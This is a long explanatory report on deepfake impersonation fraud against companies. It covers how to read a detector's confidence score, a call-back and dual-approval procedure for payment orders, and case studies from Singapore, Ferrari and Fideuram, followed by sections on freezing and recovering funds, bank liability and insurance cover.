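Moveris told Rebholz there was a 95% chance that someone had used face-swapping software in his clip. Rebholz separately felt 95% sure himself, and the match appears to be a coincidence.

The score concerns only the picture, so it does not show who Kenta was, whether he could do the job, or whether he had any connection with North Korea. A fraud can appear on camera with an unaltered face, and somebody might conceivably alter their face for a reason other than fraud, such as fear of discrimination.

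A detector's score for one clip is also not its error rate, which measures how many fakes it misses and how many real people it flags. Reading 95% as a true probability would require a test showing that about 95 of every 100 clips with that score were fake, in a mix of clips similar to Rebholz's. Without such a test, the number may only show how strongly the software scores one answer above the other.

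Moveris looks for physiological signals in recorded video, according to Biometric Update's *Startup applies psychophysiological signals to deepfake detection, releases API for devs*. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues note that detectors based on facial and biological features have been 50% to 96% accurate and need high-quality video, which an interview recorded from Google Meet may not provide.

Kenta was still very probably using a face swap. Rebholz had good reasons to suspect one before he sent the clip, including the flickering dimples, and the score was consistent with them. The same score would be much weaker evidence against a candidate who had given no other cause for suspicion.

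### A worked example with invented numbers

This example has nothing to do with Moveris's actual performance. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of fake callers and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If p is the share of all callers who are fake, the chance that a flagged caller really is fake is

0.95 × p / (0.95 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

If 1 caller in 100 is fake, then 100 of every 10,000 callers are fake, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 real callers, or 495 people. Only 95 of the 590 flags, about 16%, are correct.

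If half of 10,000 callers are fake, the detector flags 4,750 of the 5,000 fakes and 250 of the 5,000 real people, so 95% of its flags are correct. The detector's error rates are the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of callers.

Few employers know what share of their candidates are fake. Fortune (2025) reports that roughly 100 of 827 applicants for one job at Pindrop, or about 1 in 8, used fake identities. If all of them had used fake faces and every applicant had been interviewed, a flag from this imaginary detector would have been right about 72% of the time. The share with fake faces was presumably lower, since someone can use a fake identity without a fake face. Pindrop may also attract more impostors than most companies.

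An unflagged caller is more likely to be real when fakes are rare. If 1 in 100 callers is fake, only about 1 in 1,900 unflagged callers is fake, compared with 1 in 20 if half of all callers are fake.

An employer can respond to a flag with another check instead of a rejection. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 78% of callers who failed both would be fake, even if only 1 caller in 100 was fake. Two detectors that analyse the same blurry video will often make the same mistakes, so the second one adds less than this. A call to a former employer or a meeting in person doesn't depend on the video.

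## Checking a payment order that seems to come from an executive

A finance employee can check a payment order without knowing whether the face on a call is real. What matters is whether the executive gave the order and whether the company owes the money, and the employee can find out both outside the call. The following procedure would work even against a perfect fake, because no step depends on how anyone looks or sounds:

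1. Pause, and agree to nothing during the call or chat.
2. End the contact.
3. Call the executive back on a number the company already held.
4. Confirm from an independent source who holds the receiving account and why the company owes them money.
5. Have a second person check the order separately.
6. Release the payment only after steps 3 to 5 have succeeded.

This sequence combines advice from police, banks and regulators with lessons from successful frauds. No authority appears to prescribe exactly these steps in this order. Nobody seems to have timed most of them in practice, so the times given for them are estimates.

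### Pause and end the contact

A fraudster needs the victim to send the money before checking the order with anyone. The Singapore Police Force's *Operation Frontier+ III* (2026) describes a WhatsApp call on 9 April 2026 to the chief executive of a Singapore company. The caller posed as the chairman of the firm's headquarters and put the chief executive in charge of an acquisition. Between 13 and 17 April the company sent US$36.3 million. The chief executive discovered the fraud on 17 April when he asked the real chairman about the acquisition, and asking on 9 April would have prevented the entire loss.

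A pause before paying helps only if the employee uses it to check the order. It takes a few minutes, and it delays nothing if the payment isn't due until later in the day. Fraudsters usually set a deadline to prevent a pause, but some can let the victim wait. The finance director in Singapore had a whole night to think and still paid.

An employee can end the contact in seconds, though doing so takes a little nerve. The fraudsters control the meeting, including the other participants and anyone they offer to bring in as confirmation. After the employee leaves, they may also call as a "lawyer" or send an invitation to another app. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes impostors who ask almost immediately to move to an encrypted messaging service.

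An incoming call does not confirm the order either, even if the executive's name appears on the screen, because callers can fake the number a phone displays. In November 2025 the FBI (2025) told people who receive calls from supposed bank or company employees to hang up, verify the correct number and dial it themselves.

### Call back on a number the company already held

The call-back check is the most important step, because it reaches the real executive however good the imitation was. It takes perhaps five minutes if the executive answers, but it could take most of a day if the executive is on a long flight, so a company should decide in advance who else may confirm an order.

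The phone number used to check the order has to come from the company's own records. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* warns against using a phone number or email address from the message itself. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Business Email Compromise Scams* (2026) recommends verifying emailed requests through "a different medium". That is not enough by itself, because the finance director dealt with the fraudsters on WhatsApp, by phone and on Zoom, and heard the same story each time.

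Sometimes an employee can check a payment order without making a phone call. In the Association for Financial Professionals' *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026), Chris Ward of the American bank Truist describes someone who received an urgent payment request that appeared to come from their boss while the boss was sitting next to them.

Fraudsters have at least three ways round a call-back:

- **They change the number first.** A message says the executive has a new phone, and somebody saves the new number. The FBI advises verifying new contact details through a platform that the recipient has already confirmed.
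- **They take over the real number.** This is harder, and a call to the executive's office or assistant may expose it.
- **They deceive the executive.** Fideuram's chairman and the Singapore chief executive both believed the orders they passed on. The person calling back should therefore ask where the order came from. If it came from someone higher up, that person needs a call too.

A confidentiality agreement should never prevent a call-back to the executive who supposedly sent the order. The call discloses no secret, because an executive who ordered the payment already knows about the deal, and if the executive has never heard of it, the deal does not exist.

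A company can put this in its payment rules and require employees to send any non-disclosure agreement connected with a payment to its own legal department before signing. A few people, such as the head of legal and the treasurer, should always be allowed to know about any confidential payment. The "Lawyer Call" script, in which no colleague has signed yet, would then be much less effective because the employee would always have someone to ask.

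### Confirm who holds the account

An executive may confirm a deal without knowing the account number, so calling the executive back may not verify the account. In another case from *Operation Frontier+ III*, staff at a Singapore commodity trading firm received an email on 28 April 2026 that appeared to come from a supplier. The sender had swapped two letters in the supplier's domain name. The staff sent US$6.6 million to an account in Oman the next day, and discovered the fraud on 30 April when the real supplier said it had not changed its bank account. Calling the supplier's usual number before paying would have revealed the fraud.

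An independent source is one that the person asking for the money did not supply. A lawyer the requester introduced is not independent, even if the name belongs to a real partner at a real firm. The employee should look up the firm's number separately, call the switchboard and ask for that partner.

Documents and extra people in the meeting need the same treatment. In the fake conference with Singapore's prime minister, the fraudsters supplied both.

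This check may take minutes for a regular supplier, since the company has old invoices and contacts, but could take a day for a new payee. Fraudsters get round it by using a money mule account in the name of a properly registered company, as in the Neptun case. The employee also needs to know why the payee should receive the money, and should be able to find out from a contract or someone on the project, without the requester's help.

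### Get a second approval that is a second check

Dual approval protects a company when fraudsters have deceived only one employee. U.S. Bank advises companies to arrange payments so that no single person can request, approve and execute a transfer. But a second approver who simply trusts the first adds no protection. In the US$36.3 million case, the deceived chief executive told his chief financial officer to arrange the funding. As far as the police account shows, only the chief executive had any contact with the supposed chairman.

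Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose each approver misses one fraud in five. If they check independently, the chance that both miss the same fraud is

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

or 1 in 25. If the second approver simply accepts the first one's word, it stays at 1 in 5. Real colleagues probably fall somewhere in between, because they share habits and assumptions.

The second approver should therefore be someone who did not attend the video meeting, and should call the executive separately. This check might take half an hour when everyone is at work, and longer across time zones.

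Fraudsters can invite both approvers to the same call, or start with the most senior person so that nobody below feels able to object. They can also split a payment so that each part stays below the limit for a second signature, so the limit should apply to the total. The New York bank's back office was a better second check because the fraudsters had apparently never contacted it.

### Release the payment

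The company loses control of the money once the payment is released, so whoever releases it should first see a record of who called whom, on which number and when. The record takes a minute or two to read.

A fraudster may wait for approval and then send "corrected" bank details, so any change to the amount or the account should send the order back to step 3. A second payment for the same deal counts as a new order. Otherwise, fraudsters can keep asking for money after one successful deception.

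### Official guidance in 2025 and 2026

On 12 March 2025, twelve days before anyone contacted the finance director, Singapore's police, monetary authority and cyber security agency published a joint advisory on almost exactly this kind of fraud. Besides fake executives, it mentions calls with fake investors and fake officials from the monetary authority. According to the Singapore Police Force, businesses should:

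- set up protocols for verifying calls and messages, especially from supposed senior executives
- verify sudden or urgent transfer instructions directly with the people concerned, through established channels
- look for signs of manipulation in the picture and sound
- never give confidential information or money to unknown people
- warn employees about the fraud, especially those who make transfers
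- call the bank immediately and report to the police if they suspect they have fallen victim.

The second of these is essentially a call-back check and would probably have saved the money. It is not known whether anyone at the finance director's company had read the advisory. The advisory leaves companies to design the protocols themselves. Its precautions don't include dual approval or any guidance on handling a non-disclosure agreement, although it describes one as part of the fraud.

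In their April statement on the finance director's case, the Singapore Police Force repeated four of the six precautions, leaving out the warning to employees and the advice to look for signs of manipulation. When the Singapore Police Force (2026) released footage of the fake prime minister's meeting in May, they again told the public to examine the picture and sound, and to verify the content with official sources.

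The Monetary Authority of Singapore's September 2025 paper is more demanding, but it is addressed to financial institutions. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, it recommends additional verification and separation of duties for high-risk transactions, and deepfake detection on employer-issued laptops and phones. *Cyber Risks Associated with Generative Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Law, passed the advice on to dealers that the ministry regulates. Its suggestions include verification by call or video, which is weak protection against a deepfake unless the dealer starts the call using contact details already on file.

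American guidance also mixes the two approaches. In its December 2025 warning, the FBI lists visual faults to look for, but says that AI-generated content is often hard to identify and tells people to find a number independently and call it. In a separate notice about fraudsters who pose as FBI staff, it also warns of fake real-time video chats with supposed company executives.

### The question that exposed a fake Ferrari chief

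In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari reportedly exposed an impostor with a question about a book. Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, describes WhatsApp messages that appeared to come from its chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, though the number was not his usual one. The sender mentioned a big acquisition, told the executive to be ready to sign a non-disclosure agreement from "our lawyer", and said the market regulator and the Milan stock exchange already knew.

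The impostor then phoned, convincingly imitating Vigna's southern Italian accent. He said he was calling from an unfamiliar number because the matter was confidential. He added that the deal might run into difficulties connected with China and required a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against changes in exchange rates. The executive began to notice a slightly mechanical intonation and said, "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you." When the executive asked for the title of the book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

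Bloomberg saw the messages, but the account of the call comes from unnamed people, and Ferrari declined to comment. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* credits the question with preventing what could have been a major loss. That may overstate the question's effect, since the executive was already suspicious and might not have paid anyway.

It was still a very good question, because the answer was recent and private and the real Vigna could have given it easily. Many questions are worse, since a fraudster who has read an executive's email may know the answer, or a busy executive may have forgotten it. A right answer is therefore not a good enough reason to pay, though a wrong one is a good reason to stop. One success is also little evidence of how often the method works, because a victim whose question failed may never have told anyone. Calling Vigna's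 usual number would have settled the matter without a test question.

### Code words, software and name checks

A code word is quicker than a personal question and doesn't depend on a shared memory. The FBI recommends that families agree on a secret word or phrase, but gives no evidence of how often this works. A code word would probably work less well in a company, where more people need to know it and somebody is likely to put it in an email. An impostor could also call the real executive first, pose as the finance department and ask for the word.

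Caller-verification software either looks for signs of AI in the picture and voice or asks callers to prove their identity, for example with a registered device. Detectors make many mistakes, and software on a work laptop can't examine a WhatsApp call on a private phone. No published trial appears to show how many fraudulent payments such products have stopped. The nearest figure is in the Association for Financial Professionals' *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026), which reports that 17% of organisations used AI against payments fraud, but this figure doesn't show how well it worked. Even perfect software would have raised no alarm when Fideuram's chairman passed on the fraudsters' order, because he really was the chairman.

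Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a check of the payee's name before a transfer in euros. According to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025), the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name fits the account. The reply is a match, a close match, no match or "verification not possible". Worldline, a payments company, puts the average response time at about 0.7 seconds in *Verification of Payee is now live in the Eurozone*.

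Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports 57.4 million checks by the end of February 2026. In a survey for the Latvian central bank, 68% of the population had noticed name checks, and half of them said the checks had helped prevent incorrect transfers. The published results don't separate fraud from typing mistakes.

A name check is good at catching a familiar name paired with a fraudster's account number, but it can't catch a payment to a mule company under that company's own name. Payment Expert (2026) reports that fraud in Britain is now concentrated in scams where victims knowingly pay a correctly identified recipient, though many of these are purchase and investment scams against consumers.

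The warnings may also become routine. Of Worldline's checks, 38% gave a close match and 10% no match, and most of these mismatches were presumably innocent. Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee* explains that companies can generally opt out of the checks for payments they send in batches, and Worldline says many have.

A company can reasonably use all four checks as extra reasons to stop a payment. None of them can replace the call-back.

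### Running the US$499,000 payment through the procedure

The table assumes that the finance director's company had these rules and that he followed them.

| Control | When it would have applied | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal department sees any non-disclosure agreement before signature | Monday 24 March | Probably stopped: the company's lawyers would have asked the real executives about the restructuring |
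| Pause | Tuesday 25 March, after the Zoom call | Not stopped: he already had a night to think |
| End the contact | Tuesday 25 March | Not stopped by itself, but he would have disregarded the "lawyer's" later confirmation |
| Call-back check | Monday 24 March, or at the latest before payment on Wednesday | Stopped: the real chief financial officer or chief executive would have denied the order |
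| Bank check of the payee's name | Wednesday 26 March | Probably not stopped, if the fraudsters gave the mule company's real name |
| Independent reason for paying that company | Wednesday 26 March | Probably stopped: nobody outside the fraud could have explained the payment |
| Dual approval | Wednesday 26 March | Stopped if the second approver called an executive; not stopped if the approver relied on the director |
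| Release only after the checks | Wednesday 26 March | Stopped: the order had no valid confirmation |

The call-back is the most reliable of these checks, and he could have made it on the first day. If neither executive had answered, the rule would have delayed the payment, and the fraudsters would have had to keep deceiving him while he waited.

### Urgent deals and awkward calls

These checks slow down urgent deals, and a missed payment deadline can be expensive. But a real acquisition usually takes weeks to prepare, which leaves time to confirm the account and choose the approvers before the final day.

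Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) examined British rules on payment scams. It found that stronger controls appeared to have made some payments harder, but it found limited evidence of wider harm to consumers or businesses. This is only indirect evidence about call-backs inside companies, because the controls it studied are mainly at banks.

A rough calculation suggests that the checks are worth the time. Suppose a company makes 200 unusual payments a year, each check takes two people half an hour, and each person's time costs S$100 an hour. The checks would then cost S$20,000 a year. Victims of the executive impersonations on WhatsApp that Singapore police counted in 2025 and early 2026 lost an average of roughly S$1.35 million per case. Preventing one such fraud every 67 years would cover the cost of the checks, ignoring any money recovered and any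 losses from delayed payments.

Juniors may also find it hard to challenge a superior. If an employee calls back only when something seems wrong, the call implies that the chief executive might be a criminal, or that the employee can't recognise the boss. If everyone has to call back to check every order of this kind, the employee can say so, and the executive has no reason to feel singled out. The rule has to include the chairman and chief executive, since fraudsters deceive them too.

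Payment procedures alone do not prevent fraud. The American securities regulator reported on companies that had such procedures but still lost money, partly because staff did not understand the controls well enough or did not recognise that the emailed instructions were unreliable (summarised in Gibson Dunn, 2018).

Training may help. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* says losses from chief executive fraud in Britain fell in 2025 to their lowest level since comparable figures began in 2020. It credits investment in prevention and customer education, though this is the banking industry's own explanation.

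Senior executives can help most by accepting the call-back, even when they are in a hurry. An employee who has seen the real chief executive skip the check has little reason to be suspicious when an impersonator asks to skip it too.

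## Recovering the money and working out the loss

The finance director in Singapore sent the money on Wednesday 26 March 2025, and the police had control of all of it by Friday. The Guardian's February 2026 article reports the payment but not the recovery, so its readers would naturally assume the company lost about US$499,000. The real loss may be close to zero, although nobody has publicly confirmed that the company got its money back.

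### From the alert to the freeze

When the director alerted HSBC on Thursday 27 March, the bank immediately notified the Anti-Scam Centre, a unit of the Singapore Police Force. By then the fraudsters had moved over US$494,000, about 99% of the payment, from the local money mule account to bank accounts in Hong Kong, so freezing the local account alone would have saved little more than US$5,000.

HSBC's information helped the Anti-Scam Centre quickly trace the money. The centre then asked its counterpart in Hong Kong, the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre, for help. On 28 March the Hong Kong police withheld the full amount that had reached the accounts there, and the Singapore police seized the approximately US$5,000 left in the mule account.

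The recovery depended both on the fast response and on the money still being in bank accounts two days after the payment. The police have not explained why the fraudsters left it there. If the fraudsters had converted it to cryptocurrency on the first evening, an equally fast response might have recovered almost nothing.

### How a recall works

A recall is a request from the payer's bank asking the receiving bank to send a payment back. The receiving bank can't simply take the money out of its customer's account, because the customer may be innocent and could sue. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* therefore tells victims to ask their bank for a "Hold Harmless Letter or Letter of Indemnity" along with the recall. This is a promise to cover the receiving bank's losses if the recall is a mistake. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) warns that banks have different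 policies on recalls, so a company should find out its own bank's policy before it needs one.

A recall reaches only the first account the money was paid into. Fraudsters usually send the money on at once, so somebody also has to trace each later transfer and contact the next bank. This is mainly a job for the police, since a bank can see its own accounts but not what happens two banks later. In the United States, the FBI will ask banks to freeze these "second hop" accounts if it has the details when it starts.

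Fideuram's missing money went through accounts in Malta, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, a Canadian money transfer service and two bitcoin wallets, according to the headline of Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026). Investigators followed the cryptocurrency to a 48-year-old Israeli man but connected him to only a small sum. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) reports that at least US$4,260 allegedly went to an online casino account in his name.

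#### After the freeze

A freeze stops the account holder from spending the money, but it doesn't determine who owns it. The next steps depend on the country. In Hong Kong, police can refuse consent for a bank to deal with suspected criminal proceeds, which in practice locks the account. If the account holder doesn't agree to return the money, the victim usually has to sue and get a court order that the bank can act on. In Singapore, a magistrate normally decides what happens to property the police have seized.

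Several victims may also have a claim on the same account. The FBI gives an example from March 2025, when a Missouri home buyer sent over US$1.3 million to a fraudulent account after receiving a fake email from a supposed title company. The bank froze the account and found that other victims had paid into it too. The account's owner was also a victim, and fraudsters had told the owner to send US$1 million on to Hong Kong.

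That freeze saved a second victim a month later. A city government in Oregon sent over US$6 million to the same account. The receiving bank, which had already been warned about the account, asked the city's bank whether the instructions were genuine. They were not, and the city's bank recalled the payment. Federal prosecutors still filed a forfeiture action to recover the stolen funds.

Prosecutors returned almost all the money taken from Massimo Moratti, the Italian businessman deceived by a cloned minister's voice, according to il Giornale. Police had found and frozen the money by 12 February 2025, as reported in Reuters' *Italian police freeze cash from AI-voice scam that targeted business leaders* (2025).

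#### What to have ready

A victim can save time by collecting the payment details before calling. FinCEN (2026), the financial intelligence unit of the US Treasury, requires the following for a request to a foreign authority:

- the names and numbers of the paying and receiving accounts
- the names of both banks, and the countries of the branches involved
- the date, currency and amount
- a short summary of the fraud.

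It also recommends supplying the names of any intermediary banks, any cryptocurrency addresses, and the payment's reference from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. The files the fraudsters sent and the names of the chat apps they used are also useful evidence. An employee who deletes a WhatsApp conversation out of embarrassment may therefore destroy evidence the police need.

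### FRONTIER+

The Singapore and Hong Kong centres both belong to FRONTIER+, a network that lets anti-scam units contact each other directly. It began with seven jurisdictions on 21 October 2024, five months before the finance director's payment. By May 2026 it had 14 member agencies, including ones in the United States, Canada, South Africa and Dubai.

Assistant Commissioner Aileen Yap said at a press conference in June 2025 that the network had made procedures faster than they are through conventional channels (Singapore Police Force, *Operation Frontier+*, 2025). This is a member's own assessment, and the police have not published response times that would allow a comparison. Her claim is plausible because conventional channels often involve formal requests between governments, and fraudsters can move money in minutes.

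Members can also help each other reach countries outside the network. After the Singapore commodity trading firm sent its US$6.6 million to Oman, the Singapore police asked their contacts in Dubai to put them in touch with the Omani authorities. The Singapore Police Force reports that the money was "fully recovered".

Most of the money in the network's cases is harder to recover. In a joint operation from 10 March to 7 May 2026, ten members seized more than US$161 million. They were investigating people linked to over 138,000 scam cases with losses of about US$752 million, so the seizures came to about 21% of the losses. In Singapore, the seizures were S$34.9 million against losses of S$69.3 million, or about 50%. Neither percentage is strictly a recovery rate, because the police don't say whether the seized money came from the same cases as the losses. The cases also include many shopping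 and job scams, which victims may report late or for small sums.

### The FBI's kill chain

The American equivalent is the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. A victim files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, whose Recovery Asset Team checks whether the complaint is complete and meets the thresholds for the process. For a payment inside the United States, the team asks the receiving bank to freeze the account.

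Recovering a payment sent abroad involves more steps. According to the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process*, the Recovery Asset Team passes the complaint to FinCEN, the FBI's office covering that country and a local field office. FinCEN then contacts the country's financial intelligence unit, but can only encourage it to stop and return the payment, since the foreign authority acts under its own law. Victims can't ask FinCEN for help directly.

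The FBI started the process 3,900 times in 2025:

| Type of payment | Cases | Sent | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the United States | 3,574 | US$833 million | US$507 million | 61% |
| Abroad | 326 | US$331 million | US$172 million | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | US$1,164 million | US$679 million | 58% |

The FBI doesn't publish the sum sent abroad or the share frozen there. Both come from subtracting its domestic figures from its totals.

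These percentages make a typical victim's chances look better than they are. They cover only complaints that passed the initial check, and a few large successes can raise them because they measure the share of money rather than cases. The 61% that the FBI calls a "recovery rate" is the share of money that banks froze, some of which may never reach the victims.

FinCEN counts frozen and returned money separately. Between 20 January 2025 and 15 April 2026, its programme helped to stop US$268.2 million and recover US$157.3 million, about 59% of the amount stopped. Some of the rest may still be returned, since legal proceedings take time. But the share has been similar since the programme began in 2015, with just over US$1 billion recovered out of US$1.8 billion stopped, so much of the frozen money evidently stays frozen for a long time or goes elsewhere.

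If banks freeze 52% of the money sent abroad and victims get back 59% of the frozen amount, about 30% of the total returns. This is a rough estimate because the two sets of figures cover slightly different periods and cases, but it is much lower than the 58% in the FBI's headline.

### How much a delay costs

FinCEN says it has the best chance of stopping a payment reported to law enforcement within 72 hours. The FBI already used a 72-hour limit in 2019, according to ALTA's *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), a guide from the American title insurance industry. The FBI would start the international recovery process only for payments of at least US$50,000 made within that time, and only after the bank had sent a recall notice. It still applies thresholds but now tells victims to file a complaint regardless of the amount.

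Nobody appears to publish recovery rates by hour or day. The recent cases give some idea of how quickly the money can go:

| Payment | Time until someone raised the alarm | Share returned or frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Fideuram to Hong Kong, €42.565 million | Same day | All |
| Singapore finance director, US$499,000 | One day | All |
| Commodity trading firm to Oman, US$6.6 million | One day | All |
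| Fideuram to Portugal, about €52.6 million | One to two days | About 25% |
| Singapore company with the fake chairman, US$36.3 million | Up to four days | About 57% |

The Fideuram figures are the most useful because all the money came from one victim in one fraud. According to Williams, who cites a seizure decree from a Milan court, the first transfer went to a Portuguese company on 23 February 2026 and six more went to Portuguese companies the next day. Four transfers to Hong Kong followed on 25 February. That day Banco BPI, a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money, warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious. All the money from the newest transfers was recovered, but three-quarters of the money sent earlier was gone.

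The difference may also reflect how the banks in the two places acted. But it suggests 72 hours is too long a target for a company. The fraudsters had moved most of the Portuguese money within two days.

In the fake chairman case, Singapore police seized US$9.7 million locally. Another US$26.5 million had already gone to Hong Kong, where police seized just over US$11.1 million from bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. That left around US$15.5 million missing.

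A late report can still work, and it matters who receives it. In August 2025 a group of American home buyers sent over US$449,000 to fraudsters posing as their lawyers. They told their bank, and their real lawyers tried and failed to reach the receiving bank. When the FBI's team asked for a freeze, the whole sum was still in the account. A company should report to its bank and the police at the same time, without waiting to see whether the bank's recall works.

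These are also mostly cases that police chose to publicise, and police are more likely to publicise a success.

### What the Singapore company lost

Four amounts are easy to confuse in the Singapore case.

The **gross loss** is the money that left the company's account, a little over US$499,000. HRD reported that the firm "nearly lost" the money, which is misleading because the company did lose control of it before the police froze it.

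The withheld funds also come to just over US$499,000, with US$494,000 in Hong Kong and US$5,000 in Singapore. Going by the rounded figures, this is everything the director sent.

The **net loss** is the gross loss minus whatever the company got back. No public source confirms that it got anything back. The title of the police statement uses the word "recover", but the text describes the Hong Kong police withholding the money and the Singapore police seizing the rest, and does not mention a return. The statement came only ten days after the freeze, which is probably too soon for the legal steps needed to return the money. On confirmed facts, the net loss is still US$499,000. If both police forces later released the money to the company, the net loss is roughly zero. This seems more likely, because the police knew who the victim was and held all the money.

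No source reports that the director paid the US$1.4 million that the fraudsters requested on 27 March, so it counts towards the size of the attempted fraud but not towards the loss.

A company can still lose money after recovering everything it sent. This company may have had costs that nobody has reported, such as lawyers in two jurisdictions, an internal investigation and staff time. If the money had stayed frozen for a year and the company could otherwise have earned 4% on it, the delay would also have cost about US$20,000.

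### Arup and Fideuram

The same accounting works for the larger frauds, though Arup's recovery is unknown and the reports on Fideuram disagree.

In the Fideuram case, €95 million was sent and Il Post reports €36 million missing, which implies that about €59 million came back. However, the reported recoveries total only about €53 million.

The figures that Williams attributes to the court decree are much more consistent: €95.18 million sent, €42.565 million returned, €13.1 million blocked and about €39.5 million missing. On these figures, Fideuram has recovered or frozen about €55.7 million, or 58%. Williams's article is not an ideal source, because it reads like a translation of an Italian report. It also mentions a confidentiality agreement that the first Italian accounts left out. But La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* also gives €39.5 million as the missing sum, so the €59 million figure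 is probably too high.

Fideuram's half-year report to 30 June 2026 includes a €38 million provision (money set aside for an expected cost), compared with none a year earlier, according to an excerpt from the newspaper La Verità in Zazoom's *Truffato l’ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026). The provision appears to be for the fraud, which would suggest that the bank expects to get the Portuguese money back but has little hope of recovering the rest.

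| | Singapore, 2025 | Arup, 2024 | Fideuram, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gross loss** | Over US$499,000 | HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) | €95.18 million |
| **Confirmed as returned** | None | Not public | €42.565 million |
| **Withheld funds** | Over US$499,000 | Not public | €13.1 million |
| **Net loss on confirmed returns** | US$499,000 | Up to HK$200 million | About €52.6 million |
| **Net loss if all withheld funds come back** | About zero | Not known | About €39.5 million |

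Depending on what counts as recovered, the loss differs by €13.1 million at Fideuram and by the whole amount in Singapore. Anyone quoting a loss from such a case should therefore give the date and say whether frozen money counts as recovered.

### Whether the bank has to pay

The company bears the loss of any money it doesn't recover, unless it can pass that loss to somebody else. It can sue the fraudsters or the holder of the mule account, but the fraudsters are hard to find and the mule may have no money. It might also argue that its bank was at fault for making the payment, but the law in Britain, the United States and Singapore gives that argument little support when an authorised employee gave the order.

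The leading British case is *Philipp v Barclays Bank*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. Fraudsters had persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's instructions promptly, and that it does not have to question a payment the customer has clearly authorised. A bank may have to hold back a payment if it has reason to suspect that an employee is cheating the company, but a finance director who has been deceived is not doing that.

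The court allowed Philipp to continue with a separate claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to get the money back after she reported the fraud. A company whose bank is slow to try to recover a payment may therefore have a better argument than one whose bank only made the payment. The company would still need to show that faster action would have saved the money.

Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse many victims of payment scams, up to £85,000 a claim. But the scheme as introduced covers only consumers, very small businesses and small charities, and only payments within the United Kingdom, so a multinational that sends money abroad can't claim under it.

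American states govern business wire transfers mainly through Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. A bank generally has to refund a payment that nobody at the company authorised, for example after a hacker enters the order. If an authorised employee enters the order, it counts as the company's own, even if someone lied to the employee. The receiving bank can usually rely on the account number alone, unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people.

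Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, introduced in December 2024, can make banks and telecoms companies that fail in specific duties compensate victims of certain phishing scams. It does not cover payments that victims authorised themselves, so it would not have covered the finance director's payment.

These rules are harsh on a deceived company, but a bank sees thousands of genuine payments that are large, urgent and unusual, and the company is much better placed to ask its own chief executive about one. The argument against the rules is that banks can see patterns no customer can. Banco BPI evidently noticed something wrong with Fideuram's transfers by about the time Fideuram stopped making them, and the receiving bank in the Oregon case recognised a bad account.

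Companies rarely have much to gain from suing the employee, who could not repay such sums.

### Whether insurance pays

Many companies have crime or cyber insurance, but cover for hacking may not include a payment an employee made willingly. Policies often treat such payments separately, as "social engineering fraud", with a much lower limit.

Mississippi Silicon Holdings, an American manufacturer, paid about US$1 million to fraudsters posing as a supplier. Its policy with Axis Insurance covered computer transfer fraud up to US$1 million and social engineering fraud up to US$100,000. The higher limit applied only to transfers made without the company's knowledge or consent. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the insurer owed only US$100,000 because employees had approved the payments.

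Medidata Solutions, a software company, won its case in a different federal appeals court in 2018. It had sent fraudsters nearly US$4.8 million after receiving emails that seemed to come from its president and a call from a supposed lawyer about a secret acquisition, much the same story as in Singapore. The court held that Medidata's computer fraud cover applied because the fraudsters had manipulated its email system to make their messages look genuine. A fake face on Zoom or a WhatsApp message may not interfere with a company's own systems in that way, so a victim of a deepfake call might find it difficult to rely on this decision.

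Some insurance policies also require the company to check the instructions before paying. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against Star Title Partners, a Florida company, partly because the company had not verified a payment the way its policy required. A company that skips its call-back check may therefore be unable to recover the lost money from its insurer.

No source says whether the finance director's company had insurance. If it had a policy with a US$100,000 limit like Mississippi Silicon's, and none of the money came back, it would have lost about US$399,000, plus any deductible. If the police did return the money, the company could have claimed little beyond its costs, which many policies cover only in part. An insurer that has already paid is usually entitled to a share of any money recovered later.

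Before relying on an insurance policy, a company should check the limit for payments that employees were tricked into making, whether the wording covers fake calls as well as emails, what verification steps the policy requires, and how soon the company must report a loss.

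## What the figures on deepfake fraud measure

Calling deepfake fraud "industrial" can mean that there are many cases, that criminals can make the fakes cheaply and repeat them, or that victims lose a great deal of money. Any one of these can be true without the others, so it matters which one a writer means. For example, criminals may steal less money through thousands of cheap fake advertisements than through one phone call to a bank's chairman.

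In February 2026 Atherton wrote mainly about the cheap, repeatable production of deepfakes, and the AI Incident Database has decent evidence of it. Fake endorsements keep reappearing with new local faces, such as the footballer Luka Modrić in Croatia and an emergency doctor in Albania who appeared to recommend a "miracle" cream. This would be odd if each fake were expensive to make. The roundups are much weaker evidence of how many frauds occur or how much money is lost.

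### What a count of incidents can show

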